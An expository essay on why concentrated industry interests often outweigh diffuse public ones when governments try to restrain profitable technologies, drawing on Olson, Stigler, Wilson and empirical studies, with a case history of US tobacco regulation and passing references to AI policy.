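# Concentrated industry beneficiaries and the politics of restraining profitable technologies

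## Concentrated and diffuse interests

Governments sometimes try to limit a product that makes a few firms a lot of money and harms many people. This has led to political fights over cigarettes, leaded gasoline, CFC refrigerants and fossil fuels, and there is now one over artificial intelligence. Political scientists and economists have long observed that the firms tend to fight harder than the public, even when the public has as much at stake in total. Their explanation starts with how the gains and losses are distributed.

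A concentrated interest is a stake that a few people or firms hold, each with much to gain or lose from a policy. A diffuse interest is a stake that many people share, each with little to gain or lose, however large the total. US sugar subsidies, which raise the price of sugar, give growers a concentrated interest and American buyers a diffuse one, because each buyer pays only slightly more. According to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups, growers fight tirelessly for the subsidy, while shoppers don't notice they are paying for it.

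Giberson's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* tentatively traces the idea in its title to E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 book on the Smoot-Hawley Tariff, the US law that raised import duties in 1930. Schattschneider judged that the interests for and against the tariff were about equal in theory, but that nearly all the pressure on Congress came from one side. He wrote that "equal stakes do not produce equal pressures." Giberson also mentions a more recent case, in which a football team that wanted public money for a stadium put together a $4 million lobbying campaign, while its opponents raised $20,000.

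Part of the reason is free riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others paid for, because people who don't pay can't be excluded. A city resident who never gives a dollar to a clean-air campaign breathes the same air as the people who do. David Hume had described the problem by 1740. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, he argues that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, since each looks for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson turned this into a general theory of groups in 1965.

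### Restraint, incumbents, capture and pre-emption

Restraint is a ban, phase-out, cap, delay or licensing rule that keeps a usable technology from being made or sold as freely as its producers want. For example, the US began phasing down lead in gasoline in the 1970s, although refiners could still make leaded fuel and many cars still ran on it.

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market when someone proposes a rule, like the airlines that were flying when Congress began to control airline routes in 1938. Incumbents do not always oppose rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese's essay on his work, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, points to grandfather clauses, which exempt existing firms from a new requirement and so raise newcomers' relative costs. A large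 AI company is an incumbent relative to a start-up, but it can also challenge incumbents in other fields. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools, healthcare, finance, lawyers and media companies among the entrenched groups whose economic interests AI seems likely to challenge. Some of these groups may want restraint.

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress set up in 1938. It decided which airlines could fly between US states and what they could charge, and for decades it kept new airlines out and fares high. People use the term loosely, but Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as requiring that the industry intended to push regulation away from the public interest and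 acted to do so. A regulated firm's success is not enough. They consider the airline board the closest American case, but see reason to question the evidence even there. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new system, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves some. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common.

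*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially open to regulatory capture, because the technology changes fast, the firms know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. That may well be right, but capture requires a regulator, and much of the history of restraining profitable technologies concerns industry efforts to stop rules from passing in the first place.

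Pre-emption happens when a higher level of government bars lower ones from making their own rules on a subject. For instance, the 1965 US law that put a health warning on cigarette packs also barred states from requiring different warnings on the packs. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that the US Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law, and that Congress can override state law expressly or by implication. Pre-emption appeals to an industry because it can fight over rules once, in Washington, instead of in fifty states.

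### Wilson's four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies into four types by who bears the burden and who benefits. He first explored the scheme in his 1973 book *Political Organizations*. In the late 1970s, according to the website Contemporary Thinkers, he sent students to study government agencies, partly because he thought the then-fashionable capture theory was misguided. The research led to *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which gave the four types their current names.

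| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| Costs concentrated | Interest group politics. Workplace safety rules: unions want them, employers pay for them. | Entrepreneurial politics. US car safety law of the 1960s: manufacturers pay, everyone on the road gains. |
| Costs diffuse | Client politics. Sugar subsidies: growers gain, shoppers pay. | Majoritarian politics. The creation of US Social Security in 1935: most workers pay in, and most later draw a pension. |

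Each combination of concentrated or diffuse costs and benefits tends to produce its own style of conflict. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) describes these styles, drawing on Wilson's early work. When both costs and benefits are concentrated, two organized sides bargain, go to court and renegotiate, and neither wins permanently. When only the benefits are concentrated, the beneficiaries keep quiet to avoid provoking those who bear the costs. When both are diffuse, there may be little conflict.

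Restraining a profitable technology usually belongs in the entrepreneurial cell. The makers of the product pay, through lost sales or the cost of redesigning it. The people it would have harmed gain, but they are many, scattered and often unaware that they benefit. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* gives the example of "future victims of gun violence", who cannot organize because they do not yet know who they are. The cell is named after the political entrepreneur, who takes up their cause by organizing them or by making politicians fear their votes. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader took the second route. *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (Melnick 1998) recounts how he labeled votes in Congress as for or against consumers, and how the press and rival candidates spread the labels to the public. Gustavsson reports Wilson's view that politicians in such campaigns have much to win and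 little to lose by publicizing an evil, preferably one they can link to a named company. They also have little reason to compromise, since doing so would spoil the moral appeal.

According to the textbook chapter, proposals usually fail when only their opponents are organized. Wilson was more hopeful, and pointed out that Congress had passed car safety and other consumer laws over the objections of well-organized business groups. Melnick makes a similar case for clean-air rules. Reformers in the 1960s and 1970s won these rules and forced firms to spend enormous sums on pollution control. On a simple reading of Olson, such rules should hardly exist, because their costs fall on relatively few companies while their benefits go to everyone. Melnick concludes that the simple models were "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete."

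Some of this disagreement is about classification. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* sorts policies by which side is organized, so it puts environmental protection under interest group politics, because environmental groups are now well organized. Wilson sorted policies by who benefits and who bears the burden, which keeps the same laws in the entrepreneurial category however many groups form. Both descriptions can be true. Restraints seldom pass while their supporters are unorganized, and their chances improve once somebody organizes those supporters.

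The textbook's deeper reason for dropping Wilson's criterion is that politics partly determines who pays and who gains. A legislature that bans a fuel can compensate the miners, exempt the farmers or give the refiners twenty years to adjust, and each choice shifts the costs. The table is therefore more useful for describing a finished proposal than for predicting what one will contain.

Another difficulty matters more for new technologies. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of Wilson's book, relays the legal scholar Peter Schuck's question about the common situation in which nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. Wilson's scheme has no cell for that situation. People who cannot tell whether a rule will eliminate their job or save it are hard to place on either side, and each side will try to convince them that they belong with it.

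### Three things that "concentrated" can describe

A technology's benefits may be widely spread even if a few firms make the profits, because the benefits also include wages, tax revenue and consumer surplus (what users would have been willing to pay for a product, minus what they do pay). The losses from restriction differ from both profits and total benefits, because a rule rarely removes all of the benefits or removes them from everyone equally.

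Profits can be concentrated in a few firms even when most of a product's benefits go to its consumers. Suppose three firms sell a refrigerant to 100 million households and together make $2 billion a year in profit. If each household would have paid up to $200 a year more than it does, households gain $20 billion a year. Leaving wages and taxes aside, that is about 91% of the $22 billion in total yearly benefits.

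Suppose the government bans the refrigerant. If nothing can replace it, each household loses $200 a year, and the three firms have 100 million potential allies. If a substitute does the same job for $5 more a year, each household loses $5 and may never hear of the law, while the firms stand to lose $2 billion and will fight it largely alone. If the firms own the substitute, they may lose nothing or even gain. Profits and total benefits before the ban are the same in all three cases, but the losses from the ban differ, so the politics probably will too.

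This is why concentrated profits alone are a weak predictor. They pay for the lobbying, but the industry's allies are the other groups that would lose from a restriction. Like the refrigerant, AI has few leading sellers and many users, by now more than a billion, though how the gains divide between them has to be measured.

The term "concentrated losses" is ambiguous. Gustavsson notes that a cost can become more concentrated because fewer people bear it or because those people are easier to identify, and the two need not go together. Coal miners are numerous but easy to identify, and they share towns and unions. The few people who will get a rare cancer from a chemical are impossible to identify in advance. The miners are probably the more concentrated group for political purposes, although there are more of them.

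The baseline for measuring costs also matters. Gustavsson complains that Wilson never settled whether to measure them against the status quo or against a world with no government intervention, and gives the example of Swedish income tax. Cutting the marginal rate in one income bracket from 65% to 60% looks like a benefit to a few people when compared with the existing rate, but only like a smaller burden when compared with no tax at all. A similar problem arises when a government stops a product before its launch. The firm loses nothing compared with its current sales, but compared with what its investors expect, it could lose more than any company selling an old product ever has.

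### The cases and how they were chosen

Four technologies supply most of the historical evidence, and governments have restrained them to very different degrees.

Tobacco is only partly restrained. An international treaty has been in force since 2005, and many countries ban advertising and indoor smoking, but adults can still buy cigarettes legally almost everywhere, and more than a billion people use tobacco.

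Efforts to restrain leaded gasoline have almost completely succeeded, but very slowly. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Rich countries had almost entirely stopped making them by 1996, and developing countries followed by 2010. According to Melnick, American producers were slow to support the agreement and endorsed it once they saw they could profit from it.

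Fossil fuels are the least restrained of the four. Many governments tax them, price their emissions or subsidize alternatives, and a few have stopped licensing new wells, but coal, oil and gas still provide about four-fifths of the world's energy.

These cases do not show how often restraint succeeds. Most are well known because the industry eventually lost a lawsuit, a market or its reputation, and that loss produced the court documents and histories. Industries that quietly defeated every proposal against them leave far fewer records, as do products that their makers dropped at the first complaint. The fossil fuel industry has lost the least of those discussed, so including it reduces this bias, but only slightly because it is a single case.

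Studies of regulation have had the same problem for decades. DeLong notes Wilson's admission that the nine agencies in the 1980 book were "selected by no particular plan". Carpenter and Moss criticize scholars who declare a triumph for capture theory after looking at a few chosen cases. They cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes money, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. Looking for the causes of defeat among industries that lost carries much the same risk, because whatever preceded a defeat may also have preceded victories that nobody wrote up. The four histories can show how a lawsuit or a rival industry hurt an industry in a particular fight, but they don't provide a base rate for estimating the odds in the next one.

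## Why a few firms can outweigh millions of people, and when they do not

Free riding can keep people from working together even for something they all want. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) worked out which groups are likely to overcome this problem. Each member's willingness to contribute depends on how much her own effort changes the result and how much of the gain she receives.

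### Olson's inequality

Let V be the gain to a whole group from something it wants, such as a tax rebate or the defeat of a bill, and let C be the cost of obtaining it. A member who receives a share F of the gain will pay the entire cost alone if

F × V > C.

Olson illustrated this with property owners who want a tax rebate. Suppose the rebate would save the owners in a county $1 million in total, and lobbying for it costs $50,000. An owner with 8% of the property would save $80,000, so she will pay for the lobbying even if nobody helps. The owner of an ordinary house might save only $100, so he will leave the lobbying to somebody else even though he wants the rebate too.

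Olson sorted groups into three kinds. In a privileged group, at least one member would profit even from paying the full cost alone, so the group will probably get what it wants. An intermediate group has no such member, but it is small enough that people notice when somebody stops contributing. The others may then stop too, and the fear of that can keep everyone contributing. Olson thought such a group could succeed or fail. A latent group is so large that nobody notices whether one member contributes, so nobody has a reason to.

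Latent groups can still organize through selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether a person contributes. The American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' lobby, grew because farmers who joined a county bureau got priority access to a government-funded farming adviser. It had 466,000 members in 1921. An agreement then restricted the work advisers could do for the bureaus, and by 1933 membership had fallen to 163,000, even though the Federation had been winning laws that farmers liked. Olson attributed the decline to the loss of the incentive, though falling farm incomes may also have contributed.

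Industries seldom need such devices because many contain few firms. Olson cites a count of 421 trade associations in metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. But he considered business as a whole a latent group, with the same trouble organizing as farmers or workers. About 5% of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers supplied half its money, and it repeatedly failed to stop laws it opposed. Olson expected an industry to win a tariff or tax loophole that mattered mainly to itself, but to do worse on questions that divided the nation, where it would face unions and other large organizations.

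### A worked example

Suppose a proposed rule would cost five firms $10 billion a year and be worth $20 billion a year to 100 million households, or $200 each. Either side can buy a $100 million campaign that shifts the odds of passage by ten percentage points in its favor. The largest firm would bear 40% of the industry's cost. Counting only the first year, the sums look like this:

| | Five firms | 100 million households |
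|---|---|---|
| Total stake | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Group's expected gain from a campaign | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Stake of the largest firm or of one household | $4 billion | $200 |
| Its expected gain from a campaign | $400 million | $20 |
| Cost of the campaign | $100 million | $100 million |

The largest firm gains four times what the campaign costs, so it will pay for it even if the other four firms contribute nothing. Together, the households have twice as much at stake as the firms, but no single household will spend $100 million to gain $20.

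If every household gave a dollar instead, they would cover the campaign and each come out $19 ahead. But if the odds move in proportion to spending, a single household's dollar increases its own expected gain by only about a fifty-thousandth of a cent, so a household that cares only about its own budget will keep the dollar, whatever the others do. The largest firm gets $4 back for every dollar it spends.

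The number of firms matters less than how the losses divide among them. With these figures, any firm that bears more than 10% of the industry's losses would pay for the whole campaign by itself. Each of five equal firms would do so, but none of twenty equal firms would, because each would gain only $50 million. The twenty would have to agree on how to split the cost, which is much easier for them than for 100 million households, but they might still fail.

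Even the five firms will probably spend less than would be best for them jointly. As a campaign grows, each extra dollar tends to achieve less. The largest firm will stop when another dollar would save it less than a dollar, even though that dollar would still save the industry $2.50. The smaller firms already benefit from a campaign they did not pay for, so they have little reason to add to it. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

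*Collective Action*, a set of lecture slides from the University of California, San Diego, makes a similar calculation for US sugar subsidies. If the program keeps sugar 10 cents a pound above the world price, consumers pay at least $2.5 billion more a year, or about $10 each. The slides give the number of growers as 13,000, but 17 large Florida plantations produce more than half the sugar, so the program is worth about $73.5 million a year to each plantation. These plantations would lobby for it even if the other 12,983 growers did nothing. The $73.5 million counts everything consumers lose as a gain to growers, so the true figure is probably lower, but it would have to be far lower for lobbying not to be worthwhile.

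### Stigler, Peltzman and Becker

Olson explained which groups organize. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, asked what an organized industry then gets from the state. In his account, an industry gives political parties votes and resources, such as campaign contributions or fundraising by its executives. In return, the parties may provide cash, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products or help in fixing prices. Industries often prefer limits on competitors to cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. Stigler's example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry.

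One of Stigler's tests looked at limits on a new technology, the truck. By the early 1930s, trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads, and every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances (and so had less to fear from trucks) and where the roads were better. Together these three factors accounted for half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter of it for six-wheel trucks. The link with road quality could exist without any industry influence, since heavy trucks damage poor roads, but road damage hardly explains the link with the length of railroad hauls.

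Stigler thought that rules which hurt the regulated industry were exceptions that his theory could also explain. A group has more trouble getting a rule if the people the rule would hurt are few and organized. Licensing laws raise an occupation's wages by keeping newcomers out, and Stigler expected occupations that work mainly for businesses to have more trouble getting them than occupations that serve the general public. His comparison of occupations fitted this, but his estimates of when each state began licensing were weak, and more than half were statistically insignificant. His article still became the standard citation for regulatory capture, though Coglianese points out that Stigler never used that phrase in it.

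His theory could not easily explain rules that favored some consumers. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* gives the example of electric utilities that had to charge customers 500 miles from the grid the same rate as those next door to it, which is hard to see as a favor to the utilities. In 1976 Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, proposed a model in which a politician seeks the most combined support from producers and consumers. Raising the regulated price gains support from producers but loses it from consumers, so the politician stops where a further increase would lose as much support as it gained. As den Hertog (1998) points out in a survey of these theories, industries therefore rarely get everything they want, and some consumers get favors too. By the same reasoning, a politician facing both a profitable industry and a worried public may prefer a slow phase-out to a ban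 or no action.

Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, argues that deadweight cost limits how much the winning groups can gain. A deadweight cost is a loss to one group that no other group receives as a gain. Suppose a price rule brings an industry $1 billion and costs its customers $1.2 billion. If doubling the industry's gain to $2 billion would cost the customers $3 billion, they have more reason to resist the second billion than the first. A group's size relative to the people who pay also matters. Den Hertog notes that countries with few farmers tend to subsidize them, since the cost to each taxpayer is small, while countries with many farmers often tax them heavily.

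A wasteful policy gives the people it harms a reason to resist, but it does not give them the means to do so. In the worked example, blocking the rule saves the firms $10 billion and costs the households $20 billion, yet no household pays for a campaign. *When Olson Meets Dahl* adds this free-rider problem to a model of two competing lobbies. If members can conceal how much they care about a policy, free riding weakens their group's influence, and the resulting policy reflects the two sides' wishes only imperfectly. Free riding may even leave both groups better off, because they bid less against each other for the politician's favor.

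Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, called the theory an academic success and set out to judge it against what had happened since. The challenge was fair, because Stigler had cited the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1971 as evidence of the airlines' power, and seven years later Congress opened the routes to competition over the objections of most of the large airlines. Den Hertog adds that the theory could not predict which groups would gain. Research on some regulated industries found that workers had gained more than the firms.

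### Large groups and small budgets

The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell disputed Olson's claim that larger groups are worse at providing collective goods. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), they pointed out that many collective goods cost the same however many people enjoy them. Lobbying for a clean-air law costs about the same whether it will protect one million people or 100 million. But the larger population contains more people who are rich or unusually committed, and a handful of them may be enough to pay for the lobbying. Olson had considered a similar case, in which one member of a huge group finds it worth paying for everybody, and dismissed it in a footnote as "surely empirically trivial".

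Oliver and Marwell's argument is more convincing than Olson's when one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Olson's pessimism holds up well when a group is competing for a fixed sum, such as a subsidy, because every new member reduces the others' shares. Most restraints on harmful products are closer to the first case, as clean air is. Even then, a few donors will tend to spend what suits them, which may be much less than the benefit to everyone else would justify.

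Gunnar Trumbull argued in *Strength in Numbers* (2012) that diffuse interests win regularly, partly because the public distrusts concentrated ones. An industry that wants a favor must persuade people that the favor serves some wider purpose, while consumers have less to justify. Trumbull describes "legitimacy coalitions", in which officials, activists and sometimes firms unite around a claim about the public interest. Such a coalition can win a consumer protection law even if consumers never organize, because others have a reason to take up their cause. His national histories explain persuasively how this happens, but there are too few of them to establish how often it does.

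A different objection is that firms would spend a great deal on politics if they could turn $100 million into $400 million, and Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder (2003) found in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* that they usually don't. Campaigns for national office in 1999 and 2000 cost about $3 billion, when the federal government was spending around $2 trillion a year. Defense companies and people associated with them gave roughly $10 million, against more than $130 billion a year in military contracts. The three also reviewed about 40 studies of how contributions affect votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, the effect was statistically insignificant or ran opposite to the expected direction. They concluded that most donors give for much the same reasons that people volunteer or attend rallies, and that few are buying policy.

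This should lower our confidence in the worked example's figure of ten percentage points. The largest firm's $100 million has to move the odds by at least 2.5 points to break even. But contributions are only one way a firm can use money in politics. Lobbyists, research and advertising can cost much more, and a credible threat to fund an opponent costs nothing if the politician gives in.

### Tests of business influence

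The best-known test is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed US policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether each change happened within four years. They then estimated how the outcome varied with the views of people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and with the balance of interest groups for and against. Each seemed to matter when considered alone. With all three in the same model, the coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03, effectively zero, for the middle. In a separate breakdown of the interest groups, the estimated effect of business groups was nearly twice that of groups with a mass membership.

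Many journalists reported this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy. Bashir (2015) argued that the method could not support such a sharp contrast, because affluent and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things. Their views correlated at 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir simulated data with the same properties, setting the true coefficient for middle-income Americans at about 0.4. In more than a fifth of the trials, the method still estimated that coefficient as essentially zero. He also noted that the full model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

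*When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found only 185 cases where affluent and middle-income Americans disagreed, and the affluent got their way in 53% of them. But Gilens reported in *Affluence and Influence* (2012) that when the two groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points, outcomes followed the affluent and bore no relation to what the middle wanted. The total influence of ordinary Americans therefore remains in dispute.

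The result for interest groups is more reliable because it does not require separating two sets of people who usually agree. But pollsters ask about issues that are already in the news, so obscure rules, where Olson would expect an industry to do best, are mostly missing from the data.

Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues avoided that problem in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists what they were working on, which gave them 98 issues, many too obscure for pollsters to ask about, and followed each for about four years. On roughly three issues in five, policy did not change. The side with more money won only about half the time. One reason is that rich and poor organizations often worked on the same side. Another is that existing policy already reflected earlier victories by the powerful, so they had less left to ask for.

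That finding matters for restraint because a company that already sells its product freely only needs the law to stay as it is, which is the usual outcome. Bashir's figures are consistent with this. Changes favored by at least 80% of middle-income Americans happened 47% of the time, compared with 52% for changes favored by at least 80% of the affluent. An industry can therefore benefit from the difficulty of passing laws without having done much to cause it. A researcher who sees a bill fail after heavy lobbying may easily credit the lobbyists with a result that would have happened anyway.

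Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) examines when business does cause the outcome by comparing the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers, who can lose their jobs in a takeover, generally care a lot about these rules, while voters hardly ever do. Culpepper found that managers mostly got the rules they wanted while the subject stayed out of the news. Politicians deferred to their expertise and often left the drafting to committees on which business was well represented, and reporters relied on managers' expertise too. But once executive pay caused public anger, politicians had a reason to learn about it and to oppose the managers, whose technical knowledge then gave them less influence.

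Culpepper's evidence is narrow, covering four countries and one main policy area. Cause may also run in both directions, since a strong opposing campaign helps get a subject into the news. But his theory explains why the same organizations win on one issue and lose on another with no change in their wealth or numbers, which the simpler theories cannot easily account for.

Federal agencies do much of their rulemaking with similarly little public attention. They must invite public comments on most proposed rules, and one fear is that companies swamp them with technical material that nobody else can check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments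 and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. This is some evidence against that fear, at least for AI.

However, Tran and colleagues measured what people sent to the agencies, not whose advice the agencies took. Citing more research may not help commenters much. They describe an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that when an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Companies also reach officials through private meetings and other channels that a study of public comments cannot detect.

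### When the simple prediction fails

The five firms in the worked example win because every household has a tiny stake, but real benefits are often spread less evenly. Suppose $3 billion of the $20 billion benefit goes to a health insurer, which would otherwise pay to treat people made ill by the product. Raising the chance of restraint by ten percentage points is worth $300 million to the insurer, so it will fund its own campaign, and the households can free ride on it. If the two campaigns cancel out, the largest firm has spent $100 million without improving its odds. A union, church or professional association can play a similar role with less money because it is already organized for another purpose.

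Households also have votes, which Olson's inequality leaves out. Many people vote anyway, so punishing a politician who sided with an unpopular industry takes no extra effort, as long as they know he did. If the news covers the issue, or a rival candidate brings it up, a politician may decide that the industry's support is not worth having. Culpepper found this, and it fits Peltzman's model, in which losing more votes moves the politician toward the public.

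The prediction also assumes that the firms agree. If the firm with 40% of the market already makes a product that meets the proposed rule, it may gain if the rule passes while its competitors lose, and it could spend its $100 million supporting the rule. Large companies lobbied both for and against the 2009 US climate bill. Firms are more likely to disagree on broad questions that affect many industries differently, and Olson expected business to be weak on those questions.

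Finally, the side that needs a new law is at a disadvantage, because legislatures stop most proposals and one determined opponent may be enough to block a bill. This hurts an industry that wants a subsidy or an exemption, but helps it when the public wants a restriction. Public attention has to last until the bill has passed every committee and vote, while firms can keep lobbying after news coverage fades.

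## Tobacco: decades of delay, then lawsuits and a treaty

By the early 1950s, scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. American cigarette packs carried no health warning until 1966, and no federal agency had general authority to regulate cigarettes until 2009. For most of that time, tobacco companies only needed the law to stay roughly as it was. Lawsuits later forced them to release millions of pages of internal documents, which show in unusual detail how they worked to keep it that way.

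### Paying for research

In late 1953, the heads of the largest US tobacco companies turned to John Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, a 2024 review, Hill persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, because research money could amplify the skeptics.

On January 4, 1954, the companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. *TIRC Announced*, a document that later turned up in tobacco litigation, reproduces the text. The companies wrote that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to fund research through a new Tobacco Industry Research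 Committee, led by a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity". Hill & Knowlton ran the committee. According to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the committee's offices were one floor below Hill & Knowlton's in the Empire State Building.

The companies only had to make the safety of cigarettes look like an open question, because a legislator who thinks the science is unsettled has a respectable reason to wait, and few people object to more research. In 1972, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described the strategy of the previous two decades as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

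Some of the companies' own scientists had few doubts. In 1953, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed 78 papers and concluded that they tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The research the industry paid for mostly avoided the subject. In a 1989 survey of scientists funded by the committee's successor, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

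Nobody can say how many years of delay this caused. Americans still learned about the danger, but slowly. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 41% said smoking was a cause of lung cancer, and by 1999 the figure was 92%. Delays at a single agency are easier to measure. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how Philip Morris used political and administrative tactics against the Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of secondhand smoke, a strategy the company called "sand in the gears". They calculate that it held up the assessment for two and a half years, until December 1992.

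Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, has long campaigned against the industry and is one of the main historians of its documents. His group's papers quote the companies at length, but they are less reliable about how much each tactic achieved.

### Recruiting other people to object

By the 1990s, few politicians wanted to hear from cigarette companies, so the companies looked for others to speak for them. *Hiding in the Shadows* (Velicer and Glantz, 2015) describes one such effort in Massachusetts. In 1996 the state passed a law requiring tobacco companies to disclose the ingredients of each brand. Two months later, Philip Morris hired a communications firm, Chayet, to build a coalition against the regulations that would implement the law.

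Chayet first approached Kraft Foods, which Philip Morris owned, and argued that "food police" might use the same principle against products containing fat or caffeine. It then met 15 representatives of local trade associations and businesses over lunch. Most of these groups sold gasoline or ran convenience stores, or represented companies that did. Chayet sent them a list of "facts" about the harm to trade secrets and the state's economy, and several submitted written comments with similar arguments. An association of convenience stores warned that tobacco companies might pull cigarettes from the shelves and drive its members out of business. No tobacco company testified at the state's hearing.

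Philip Morris also paid for a poll of 2,000 adults. About three-quarters of both smokers and nonsmokers favored disclosing ingredients, but 75% of smokers and 68% of nonsmokers thought it was a good argument that 50 states should not have 50 different sets of rules. To oppose a similar bill in Vermont, which is known for ice cream and maple syrup, the company planned to warn that the state might next demand the recipes for "ice cream to pancake syrup".

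The store owners had an interest in cigarette sales, but probably not a large enough one to organize a campaign on their own. Philip Morris paid for the organizing, as the largest firm does for everyone in Olson's theory. It is less clear that the coalition changed anything, because the companies defeated the Massachusetts rules in court and the Vermont bill died in committee before Philip Morris had carried out its full plan.

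### The 1965 label

In January 1964, the US surgeon general, the government's chief spokesman on public health, concluded in a report that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Within months, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, ordered tobacco companies to warn, in these or similar words, that smoking "is Dangerous to Health" and "May Cause Death from Cancer and Other Diseases". The warning had to appear on packs from January 1965 and in advertisements from that July.

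The companies lobbied hard against the order. To remind Congress of the taxes they paid, they handed out brochures such as "Tobacco—a vital U.S. Industry" (exhibited by the University of Delaware Library). But they seem to have decided that some law was inevitable. The National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation* reports that they accepted a weak label on packs in return for a ban on anything stronger. Congress's 1965 law required packs to say "Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It barred the FTC, the states and local governments from requiring any other warning on packs, or any warning in advertisements, until 1969. The *New York Times* called it "a shocking piece of special-interest legislation".

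Investors seem to have been unworried by the 1964 report and the labeling law. *The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market*, a study of share prices from 1950 to 1965, found that neither had a significant effect on the companies' value, though the cancer scare of 1950 and a British medical report in 1962 had lowered it. Investors may have expected both the 1964 report and the law, so this doesn't prove that the law was harmless to the industry. But the FTC found "virtually no evidence" that the label had any significant effect on smoking.

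The label later helped the companies in court, where they could tell juries that every pack had carried a warning. The law, as Congress revised it in 1969, also pre-empted some claims. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that smokers could not use state law to argue that cigarette advertising after the 1969 revision should have carried better warnings, although they could still sue for fraud.

*Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) concludes that the companies were the long-run winners in 1965. The historian Allan Brandt, whom Friedman interviewed for History.com, also considers the rules very weak, but thinks they showed that Congress could regulate a powerful industry at all. Both assessments depend on what would have happened if Congress had done nothing. The FTC's stronger warning might have taken effect, or the companies might have delayed it in court for years.

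### Giving up television

In 1970 Congress banned cigarette commercials from television and radio, where the industry had been spending about $200 million a year. In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, had told a Senate committee that the companies would end broadcast advertising by September 1970 if Congress exempted them from the antitrust laws so that they could stop together.

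That condition makes sense if cigarette commercials mainly moved smokers from one brand to another. Suppose two companies each earn $100 million before advertising, and either can take $30 million from the other by spending $20 million on television. If both advertise, the gains cancel out and each makes $80 million, compared with $100 million if neither does. A company that advertises alone makes $110 million and leaves its rival with $70 million, so neither will stop first, even though a ban would make both $20 million better off.

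The companies had another reason to give up broadcast advertising. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission decided that its fairness doctrine, which required stations to broadcast both sides of a controversial issue, applied to cigarette commercials. Stations that ran the commercials now had to give free time to messages against smoking. Doron's *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (1979) values that time at about $50 million a year. Cigarette consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6% a year from 1968 to 1970, when the messages were on air, compared with 1.6% a year from 1964 to 1970. Once the commercials stopped, stations no longer had to run the messages against smoking, and most of those messages disappeared.

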